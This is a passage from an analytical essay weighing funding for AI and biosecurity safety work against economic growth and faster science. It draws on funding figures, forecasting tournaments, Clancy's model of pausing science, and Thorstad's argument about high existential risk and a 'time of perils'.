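World output was about $111 trillion in 2024, and about 2% of that, or $2.2 trillion, goes to research and development. So the world spends roughly a thousand dollars on research and development for every dollar that these philanthropists give to AI safety and biosecurity. People in Crawford's thread were using figures that implied a ratio of twenty thousand to one. If returns are logarithmic, the advantage of the next dollar for safety over the next dollar for research and development has fallen by a factor of about twenty in around six years. It may have fallen further,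 since the philanthropic total leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. Safety is still neglected, with about a fiftieth of Ord's target, but an argument that relied on the old ratio needs to be updated with the new one.

More money may be coming to AI safety. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists hold about $370 billion and could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would double the 2026 total.

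The number of people has grown more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, up from the same author's count of 400 for 2022. One reader noticed that the author kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the current number might be 50% to 100% higher, which would still be only about 2,200 at most.

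Another reader pointed out that OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees, ten times as many as in 2021. This reader guessed that the workforce building more capable AI was growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety research. If so, safety research was becoming more neglected relative to AI development in those years, even as it became less neglected relative to research in general. A third reader compared the field with Britain's green economy, which employed about 690,900 people in 2023. The comparison shows that AI safety is small, but it doesn't help us work out how large the field should be.

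The money is also spread unevenly among dangers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of that money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Each danger has its own *a* and its own *S*, so a donor could reasonably think that work on AI safety is close to its best level while work on biosecurity is far below its own.

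Growth work also varies in how neglected it is. The thousand-to-one ratio applies to a chemist considering a job in industrial research. Someone campaigning for faster approval of new housing would join a much smaller group, and that work may be neglected too. Comparing the average safety job with the average growth job therefore exaggerates the difference between the best opportunities in each.

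### Working early and working late

Safety work is early if it comes long before the danger it is meant to prevent. Whether research done in a given year is early or late therefore depends on when the danger arrives, which the researchers don't know.

The main reason to wait is that people understand distant dangers poorly. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learns that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

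Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. Building a field compounds, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with each step waiting for the one before it. Ord was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

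He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on planning, training and building the field, and leave most of the specialised research for later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other scientists.

Cotton-Barratt added that not knowing the deadline is a reason to do direct work early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger arrives in ten years, after 10,000 person-years of work on it, and a 90% chance that it arrives in fifty years, after 300,000 person-years. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra year of work aimed at each case is proportional to its probability divided by the total work done by then. This is one in 100,000 for the early case and one in 333,000 for the late one. Although the early case is nine times less likely, work aimed at it is worth more than three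 times as much, because only people alive and working now can prepare for it.

He then applied this to AI, using guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total, and that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem. Multiplying these makes work on early arrival about three times as valuable as work on later arrival.

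The result is fragile because replacing the factor of ten with the lowest guess, 1.4, cuts it to about 0.46 and reverses the advice. Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which work done now attracts proportionally more work for as long as the field exists. In that model, work on later arrival was about 50% more valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively suggested that people were doing too little to prepare for AI arriving soon.

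In 2014, Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his own median for AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. The estimate has hardly changed, but the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12. His range is still very wide, with an 80% chance that such AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

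Because the timing is so uncertain, Ord wants governments to prepare for advanced AI to arrive early without dropping slow projects. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also thinks AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today. This increase is sometimes larger than the value slow work loses because it might finish too late. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Wiblin, he recommends that individuals specialise, so that somebody prepares for each plausible date and no one has to prepare for all of them.

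### Careers and savings

Money is more flexible than labour. A donor who isn't sure which danger matters most can invest the money and decide later. Ord calculated that at a real return of a few percent a year, the money buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. People can't store a year of work in the same way. A young researcher can spend the year training instead, but ten years of training in one speciality is hard to transfer to another.

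Saving to spend on safety later does more good than spending now only if investments grow faster than the value of a safety dollar falls. A donor who invests $100 at 5% has $105 a year later. If total spending on safety has tripled by then and returns are logarithmic, each dollar does a third as much good, so the $105 does only as much as $35 would have done at the start. By the same reasoning, saving looks better when other donors are leaving the field. Donors who save also risk a catastrophe happening before they spend the money.

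Coefficient Giving also favours speed. It argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Some years earlier, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* similarly argued that donors should probably be spending more on preventing disasters from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It estimated that funding linked to effective altruism had grown by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, to about $46 billion. One of the donors it named was the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, which shows the danger of planning around money that others expect to give later.

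AI safety may now be shorter of people than of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people are available to find and check projects. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He says that if he hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

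This was a recruitment notice, and some readers weren't persuaded. One, a former temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million straight away. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted other donors, some were waiting for staff to review them, and some would spend extra money usefully but not well enough to meet his team's standard, which is how diminishing returns appear to a funder. He also said that finding a founder for a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

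If Muehlhauser is right, an extra person who can judge projects or start one is worth far more to the field than their salary, and the case for choosing safety is stronger for such people than for donors. The case is weaker for someone who would be one of many applicants. One commenter complained that appeals like this lead thousands of able people to apply to organisations that reject nearly all of them.

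Money can also help people change careers. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, offers grants to those switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The grants generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000, which gives some idea of what it costs to redirect a career. If society had trained too many people, moving them back might cost a similar amount per person.

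### When to accept too much safety

A society has to decide how much to spend on safety before it knows how useful the spending will be. Suppose *a* is either 1 or 10, and each unit spent on safety reduces the good from growth by one unit. If the society knew *a*, it would spend 1 unit when *a* is 1 and 10 units when *a* is 10. The table shows how much good it loses by guessing wrong.

| | Society spends 10 units on safety | Society spends 1 unit on safety |
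|---|---|---|
| Risk is high and safety work is very useful (*a* = 10) | No loss | Safety underfunded: loses 14.0 |
| Risk is low and safety work is less useful (*a* = 1) | Safety overfunded: loses 6.7 | No loss |

Underfunding loses about twice as much as overfunding. If these were the only two options, the society should spend the larger amount whenever the high case has a probability above 32%, even if the low case is twice as likely.

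A society can also spend an amount in between, and with logarithmic returns the best amount is the average value of *a*. If the high case has a 20% probability, that is 2.8 units. Four times out of five, the society will later find that it spent nearly three times what the low case required. It deliberately spends more than the most likely case requires, and this is the right decision given what it knows at the time.

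How far to overinvest should depend on the probabilities. Someone who wanted only to limit the worst possible regret would spend about 4.7 units in this example, whether the high case had a probability of 40% or 1%. At 1%, the best amount is 1.09. Ord told Wiblin that people often make the mistake of choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than to do the most good. He was thinking of people who avoid long projects because AI might make the work obsolete, but the same mistake can also lead to too much safety spending. Cotton-Barratt worried instead that too few people may volunteer to prepare for a danger with a 1% chance of arriving soon, because 99 times out of 100 they will look foolish.

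The permanence of extinction is also no further reason to spend more than the best amount, because the value of *a* should already include everything that humanity would lose. If the society knew that *a* was 1, the loss from spending ten times too much would be nearly five times the loss from spending ten times too little. The case for overspending is that the society doesn't know *a* and can correct overspending more easily than underspending.

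Suppose excess safety spending cuts the world's growth from 3% to 2.9% a year for ten years, after which people learn that the danger was small and stop the excess spending. The economy is then about 1% smaller than it would have been, or about four months behind. By the break-even formula, in a million-year future that delay is worth a cut in extinction risk of about one in three million, so a decade of excess that had even a modest chance of preventing a catastrophe would easily be worth it. But in a 700-year future, the extra spending would have to cut the risk by about one in 2,100.

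This reasoning doesn't support excess if the extra money buys very little protection. A danger can be enormous while *a* is still small, because nobody knows how to reduce it, and such a danger belongs in the bottom row of the table. The reasoning also doesn't support excess that people can't easily undo. A government can cut a research budget after ten years, but a permanent ban on a useful technology or a generation of narrowly trained specialists is harder to reverse. Ord and Cotton-Barratt both worry that confident warnings of early danger could discredit the field if nothing happens, making people less willing to listen when the danger is real. A society that wants to err towards safety would do better to begin with things that keep their value if it has misjudged the danger, such as general scientific training, faster vaccine development and money it can still spend on something else.

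## Whether the argument depends on overrating existential risk

The calculations so far took the size of the risk as given, but many critics think that advocates of safety work greatly overestimate it, and that safety looks better than growth only because of these inflated estimates. Asking the experts doesn't help much, because few people would spend a career on engineered pandemics if they thought one would never happen. High estimates from people in such a field may mostly reflect who chose to join it.

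Groups like this are easy to find. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 50.5%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question in 2023, their mean estimate was 16.2% and their median was 5%. Some of the gap may be due to the large advances in AI between the two surveys and the slight difference in wording, but much of it probably exists because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend events about its risks.

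### What a lower risk does to the argument

Safety workers can't remove more risk than there is, so a lower risk shrinks *s*, the cut in risk in the break-even formula. If the total existential risk is 0.1%, for example, nobody can cut it by a percentage point. How much this matters depends on how long the future is.

The table shows how far a growth project would have to bring progress forward to do as much good as a safety project that removes a thousandth of whatever existential risk exists.

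| Total risk | Cut in risk from the safety project | Equivalent progress, if the future lasts a billion years | Equivalent progress, if it lasts 700 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 111,000 years | 28 days |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,100 years | 2.6 days |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 years | 6 hours |

In the billion-year future, even if safety advocates overrate existential risk a hundredfold, the growth project would have to bring progress forward by a thousand years to do as much good as removing a thousandth of that risk. In the 700-year future, with the same overestimate, it would have to bring progress forward by only six hours. Ord estimates that even this would take more than five million years of average human effort. But removing a thousandth of all existential risk might also take an enormous effort, so growth could still be the better investment.

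Based on the rough costs quoted earlier, biosecurity and growth are equally valuable if the future lasts about 5,000 years. If a safety dollar removes only a tenth as much risk as those figures imply, the future has to last 50,000 years before safety is better, and if it removes only a hundredth, 500,000 years. That is a serious problem for someone who shares Cowen's guess of another 700 or 800 years, but it makes little difference to someone who expects millions.

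The table also assumes that the project removes the same share of a small risk as of a large one. Whether it does depends on why the risk is small. If engineered pandemics are unlikely because few people want to cause one, screening DNA orders should still stop the same share of attempts. But if they are unlikely because laboratories and governments already prevent nearly all of them, one more worker may have little left to do.

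### What people have estimated

The best-known estimates come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, including one in ten from AI, about one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. These figures are one philosopher's considered judgements from six years ago.

The most careful attempt to collect other people's estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately over a year or two. The rest were mostly specialists in dangers such as AI and biosecurity. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with people of their own type, debated them in mixed groups, and finally read what other groups had written. They could revise their forecasts at each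 stage. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions about the near future, persuasive arguments, and correct predictions of what other participants would say.

The experts and superforecasters never converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported in 2023 that the median expert's probability of extinction by 2100 was six times the median superforecaster's. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

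The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists answered questions in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

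| Who, and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
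| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The 2026 figures are for an event much less severe than extinction, so they don't show that experts have become more worried. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and the median superforecaster 9%, several times their figures for extinction.

Even the superforecasters' estimate of 1% is ten times the lowest risk in the earlier table. If Ord's estimate of one in six is right, safety work is worth about 17 times what it would be at 1%, assuming it removes the same share of the risk. That factor can determine whether safety or growth is the better choice if humanity has a few thousand years left, but not if it has many millions.

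### Whose forecasts to trust

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) sides with the superforecasters, pointing to participants' estimates of the risk from natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that such a disaster would kill more than 10% of people by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Someone's opinion of AI shouldn't change their estimate of this risk more than tenfold, so part of the difference seems to come from temperament. Clancy can see why unusually pessimistic people would become experts in catastrophe, but not why unusually optimistic people would do well in forecasting tournaments, where misplaced optimism loses points.

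He also notes that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates themselves. Among the experts, the fifth who predicted best put total extinction risk at 1.1%, while the fifth who predicted worst put it at 32%. Older evidence also suggests that experts overestimate risk. For a 2014 report, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, but only one seems to have occurred.

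Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The researchers think this pattern fits people seeking evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong.

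Recruitment may have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the experts were more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that specialists who stay for months of argument about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas. Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how people express them. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could matter here.

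These are good reasons to discount the experts' figures, but the superforecasters' record has since got worse on AI, the subject on which the two groups disagreed most. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the groups were almost equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

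The experts were less wrong about the speed of AI, but that doesn't mean they are right about extinction. Across all participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risk. Still, these results weaken the case for preferring superforecasters because of their skill. Individual experts and superforecasters both did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change. Expecting little change works well for most questions, but it would fail badly on an unprecedented event.

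Selection into the field also can't show that a risk is low. Some people join because they are gloomy, and others because the evidence worried them. An outsider who can't tell how many of each there are should move their estimate some way towards the superforecasters' estimate, without treating it as the truth.

### Clancy's model of faster science

At the time, Clancy ran a programme at Open Philanthropy that funded ways to make science work better. Some colleagues feared that faster science would bring dangerous technology sooner. To test this, he modelled a world that pauses science for one year.

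Clancy counts two losses from the pause, in income and in health. New technology raises income in the leading economies by about 1% a year, and he estimates that missing a year of science would cut this to 0.75% for one year, leaving everyone afterwards about 0.25% poorer than otherwise. Medicine would fall about seven months behind. These losses take 74 years to arrive on average, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to spread around the world. To compare the two losses, he treats a year of healthy life as worth the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. He leaves out the value of knowledge for its own sake.

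He also discounts the benefits by 2% a year to account for the chance that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that we can no longer use past trends to predict what science will do for people. The 2% is his assumed annual probability of such a change, not a pure time preference.

The danger in the model is that, around 2038, small groups become able to design new pandemics, which raises everyone's yearly chance of dying by an amount *d*. A one-year pause in science delays this by a year. Clancy leaves out the dangers of AI because companies drive AI progress more than academic science does.

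The break-even risk can be worked out from a simplified case in which a child is born just as the danger begins and will later have a child of their own. An extra year of danger has a probability *d* of killing the first child, which would also prevent the second from being born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The year of science that brought the danger forward also makes the second child's life 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through health. The gain equals the loss when 2*d* is 0.386%, or when *d* is about 0.19% a year.

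In the fuller model, which uses realistic delays and death rates, the break-even is 0.13% a year. Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. Extinction aside, faster science would therefore do more harm than good only if, every year, it led to something deadlier than Covid-19 was in 2021.

To estimate the size of the danger, Clancy used the forecasts that the superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts gave in the tournament. He inferred yearly rates from their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and corrected for those who expected AI to transform or end the world first. The table shows how much good each group's forecasts imply a dollar spent on science does, compared with giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

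| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of dying, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Deaths equal to another 2021 of Covid | Every 48 years | Every 2.5 years |
| Good done per dollar of science (69 with no new danger) | 68 | 48 |
| Added chance of extinction, per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which the pause is better | 19,000 years of today's welfare | 95 years of today's welfare |

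If engineered pandemics can kill many people but can't end civilization, the benefits of science far exceed its harms on both forecasts. Even the experts' figure for *d* is less than a third of the break-even value. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that he had expected a muddled answer that changed with the forecasts.

Once extinction is included, whether a year of science is worth the risk depends on the value of the future. On the superforecasters' numbers, the benefits of a year of science equal about 11 days of the whole world's present welfare, while facing the danger a year earlier adds a 1-in-625,000 chance of losing the entire future. The risk therefore outweighs the benefits if the future is worth more than 625,000 times 11 days, or about 19,000 years of present welfare. On the experts' numbers, the benefits are about 8 days and the added risk is 1 in 4,375, so the break-even is only 95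 years.

Someone who trusts the experts should therefore want the pause if they expect even a couple of good centuries, while someone who trusts the superforecasters should want it only if they expect tens of thousands of years or a much richer world. If average incomes were ten times today's, each year would count for about 2.2 times as much in Clancy's model, and the break-even under the superforecasters' estimates would fall to roughly 9,000 years. If humanity had 700 or 800 years left at today's standard of living, Cowen's answer would depend on which group he believed.

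The extinction figures are the weakest part of the model. Participants answered those questions after the tournament, without the months of debate they had given to smaller pandemics. There were also only 14 experts. The two groups' implied extinction risks differ by a factor of about 140, compared with 18 for the added chance of dying.

Clancy gives three-to-one odds that the superforecasters are right. Weighting the two extinction estimates by those odds gives an annual risk of 1 in 17,000, which is 36 times the superforecasters' figure, and lowers the break-even to about 500 years. People who think the critics are probably right, but aren't almost certain, should therefore still act on a risk much higher than the critics' estimate.

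Clancy has two more reasons for optimism. If the experts are right about the danger, he thinks there is an even chance that the discoveries behind it have already happened, in which case slowing science now would achieve nothing. Allowing for that chance would roughly double the break-even, to about 1,000 years. He also sees an even chance that faster science would lower the risk by producing defences sooner, which might cancel the remaining risk. Multiplying his odds together, he finds about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He doesn't weight that 6% by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models this far from experience. He advises funding both faster science and protection against its dangers, and in most cases judging each separately.

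The model estimates whether faster science is good or bad, and a return of 68 on the dollar means only that it is good. A graduate or donor has to choose among options, and safety work or better-chosen growth work could return more. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that a return of 70 would fall short of Open Philanthropy's own standard, and that the attraction was improving how all science works. He supposed that a billion dollars a year made the world's $360 billion of science 10% more productive, a percentage he said he was making up. That spending would return about 2,500 on the dollar.

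### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Clancy also notes that a tiny chance of a huge future can outweigh everything else in his model. If humanity has a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy, with a billion times today's population for billions of years, that chance alone is worth at least a million years of today's welfare. The pause would then be better even under the superforecasters' forecast.

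Many people think an argument that reaches this conclusion must be flawed. Philosophers illustrate the problem with *Pascal's mugging*, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can keep raising the promise until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Crawford made this objection to the case for safety in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*. He argued that if 10^15 future lives are at stake, advocates might accept any sacrifice to reduce risk even slightly. He asked whether they would delay progress by 10,000 years to cut existential risk by 0.001%, the trade-off Bostrom's figures imply.

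One commenter said yes in principle, but thought that in practice someone asking for a billion dollars could probably persuade them that a plan had a 0.001% chance of preventing a catastrophe, because nobody knows what a probability that small looks like. Another worried less about Pascal's mugging than about fooling themselves over the size of the risks. This returns to the objection that the estimates are inflated, since the larger the future at stake, the more any error in the probability changes the expected value.

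Rohin Shah, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, denied that the probabilities were tiny. He guessed offhand that the whole AI safety community could reduce existential risk by about three percentage points. Another commenter agreed that a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk looks dubious, but thought that people commonly and sensibly act on chances of one in several thousand when enough is at stake.

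Shah's three points are for the whole community, though, and one person's share is far smaller. A commenter objected that Pascal's mugging is about how much a particular action changes the risk, not about the total risk. The reply was that this would also rule out most political work and most scientific experiments. One donation to a referendum campaign for more science funding almost certainly won't decide the vote, but the campaign as a whole may well win. The same applies to growth work, where someone who adds 0.0000001% to the growth of the world economy can claim that their work is worth billions a year if the effect compounds for centuries.

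Carl Shulman would not support "arbitrary huge sacrifices of the current generation" for tiny reductions in risk, even if the arithmetic favored them. He thought work on AI and biological dangers was so neglected that it was the better choice even without putting an extreme value on the future. According to one commenter, Bostrom also sets limits, and in *Superintelligence* he would reserve the resources of one galaxy out of millions for people already alive, even if later beings could get more out of them.

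The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. If they are right, safety work cannot lower the risk by three percentage points, as Shah guessed. But his guess is 30% of the one-in-ten risk that Ord gave for AI. Removing the same share of 0.38% would lower the probability of extinction by about 0.11 percentage points, or one in 900, which is still far too large for a Pascal's mugging. To show that the argument is one, a critic has to show that safety work removes only a minute share of the risk.

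Estimates of what safety work achieves vary far more than estimates of the risk. If the AI safety community achieved Shah's reduction of three percentage points for $20 billion in total, each million dollars would cut the risk by 1.5 in a million on average. Greaves and MacAskill's biosecurity figure implies a cut of about two in a trillion per million dollars. These estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, while the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of six on total extinction risk. Some of the gap may be real, since AI and pandemics are different problems, but no forecasting tournament has tested either figure.

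The point about collective effort holds however low the risk is. The comparison with growth work also holds, but it shows only that the cases for safety and growth both involve multiplying small chances by large numbers. Shulman's limit on sacrifice still applies, but his claim that safety work is the better choice without extreme valuations relied partly on his own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If he used the superforecasters' estimates instead, he would have to show again that safety work is worth its cost to people now alive.

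## Whether the argument fails if the risk is very high

Suppose instead that every century is as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, with a one-in-six chance of catastrophe. Humanity would then have about a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years and about one chance in 80 million of lasting ten thousand. The objection that the argument for safety works only if the risk is lower than its advocates say rests on these odds.

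The philosopher David Thorstad makes this case in detail in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as we do and that we should maximise expected value, so advocates of safety can't attribute his conclusion to his ethics. He starts from a simple model that Ord devised.

### What one safer century is worth

In the model, humanity faces the same probability *r* of extinction in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is

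*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, the round figure Thorstad uses for a pessimist, this comes to 4*v*, or the value of four centuries like the present one. If *r* is 0.1%, it comes to the value of nearly a thousand such centuries.

Now suppose a safety project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and does nothing about later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If it survives, it has this century for certain, the next with probability 1 − *r*, and so on, which is worth *v*/*r* in total. The project therefore adds

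*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The *r* cancels out because a higher risk gives the project more danger to remove but shortens the future that the project saves, and the two effects are equal. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, which is a great deal of human life but not an astronomical amount. A project that removed a trillionth of the risk would be worth less than one year of one person's life.

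High risk weakens the argument more if a project reduces risk by a fixed number of percentage points rather than by a fixed share. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only six months when it is 20%.

Wiblin suggested to Cowen that a larger risk is probably easier to reduce. If the same effort removes the same share of any risk, safety work is worth as much to a pessimist as to an optimist. In this model, a high risk strengthens the case only if the same effort removes a larger share of a large risk than of a small one. That could happen if nobody has yet tried the obvious precautions. But a risk may also be large because nobody knows how to reduce it. Cowen agreed with Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler, but then gave an example of a risk that would be hard to reduce. He said that even if we knew the world would survive only as a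 society of hobbits, we would have no good way to get there, and trying would take a brutal totalitarianism that might itself cause a nuclear war.

Thorstad tries several ways to defend the pessimist's argument. One is to let the value of each century rise. If value rises in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century from now is worth a hundred times this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50 centuries like ours when *r* is 0.2%, but only half a century when *r* is 20%. If value rises with the square of time, the figures are about 50,000 and 4.5. Faster growth raises both figures but widens the gap between them, so pessimism reduces the value of lowering risk by a larger factor.

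Exponential growth is again the exception. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future has no limit if value grows by 25% a century, or only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad finds such growth implausible over long periods, for much the same reasons as Ord and Daniel.

Another way is to suppose that today's work also makes later centuries safer. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries is worth ten centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, from 20% to 18%, is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. These gains are large, and the projects are more ambitious than any that have been proposed, but the gains are still far smaller than the billions of years in Bostrom's argument.

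### If the danger passes

The way to save the argument is to assume that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a *time of perils*, in which a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives such a period, the risk drops to a low level and stays there.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and the later risk is *q* per century. A project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Humanity then survives the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1), and the safe period that follows is worth *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The product of these three quantities is nearly all of the gain when the later risk is low. The rest comes from the value of the dangerous centuries and is always less than *fv*.

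Suppose the current risk is 20% per century, a project removes a tenth of this century's risk, and the risk later falls to 0.01% per century. The safe period is then worth 9,999 centuries like ours. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999, or about 160 centuries. If it lasts twenty, humanity has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the nineteen dangerous centuries after this one, and the gain falls to about 2.9 centuries, plus 0.1 for the dangerous period. The table gives the gain for other cases.

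| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

At one point Thorstad's text gives the later risk in the 160-century case as 0.1%, but his formula and table produce 160 centuries only if that risk is 0.01%.

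Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and should do almost anything to improve those odds. If it lasts for a year, the chance of surviving is less than one in 10^35, and the person would do better to enjoy the remaining days.

The formula shows that pessimism doesn't always weaken the case for safety. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, a project that removes a given share of the risk gains the most when the risk is about 1/*N* per century. If the danger lasts two centuries, the project is worth 160 centuries at a risk of 20% and only 10 at a risk of 1%, so the pessimist has much more reason to choose safety. If it lasts twenty centuries, the project is worth about 19 centuries at a risk of 5%, 8 at a risk of 1% and 3 at a risk of 20%. Thorstad describes a "dialectical flip", in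 which people who argue that the risk is high may be helping their opponents. He is right if the danger lasts, but people who think the risk is high now and will be over within a century or two aren't helping their opponents.

### Small cuts that aren't small

Thorstad thinks many published estimates tacitly depend on later safety. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, about 10^16 lives in all. He calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

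Thorstad points out that the cut is larger than it sounds, because Bostrom must mean a cut in the risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. No generation controls the risk for that long. If the goal is an average risk of one in a million per century and the risk in our own century is one in ten, a hundred thousand later centuries would have to be free of risk to make up for ours.

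Bostrom's figure is about right if later centuries will be safe anyway, because reducing this century's risk then raises the chance of a long future by almost as much. If humanity has an even chance of being safe after this century, the figure falls by half. If the danger continues, the figure falls to a small fraction of its original value.

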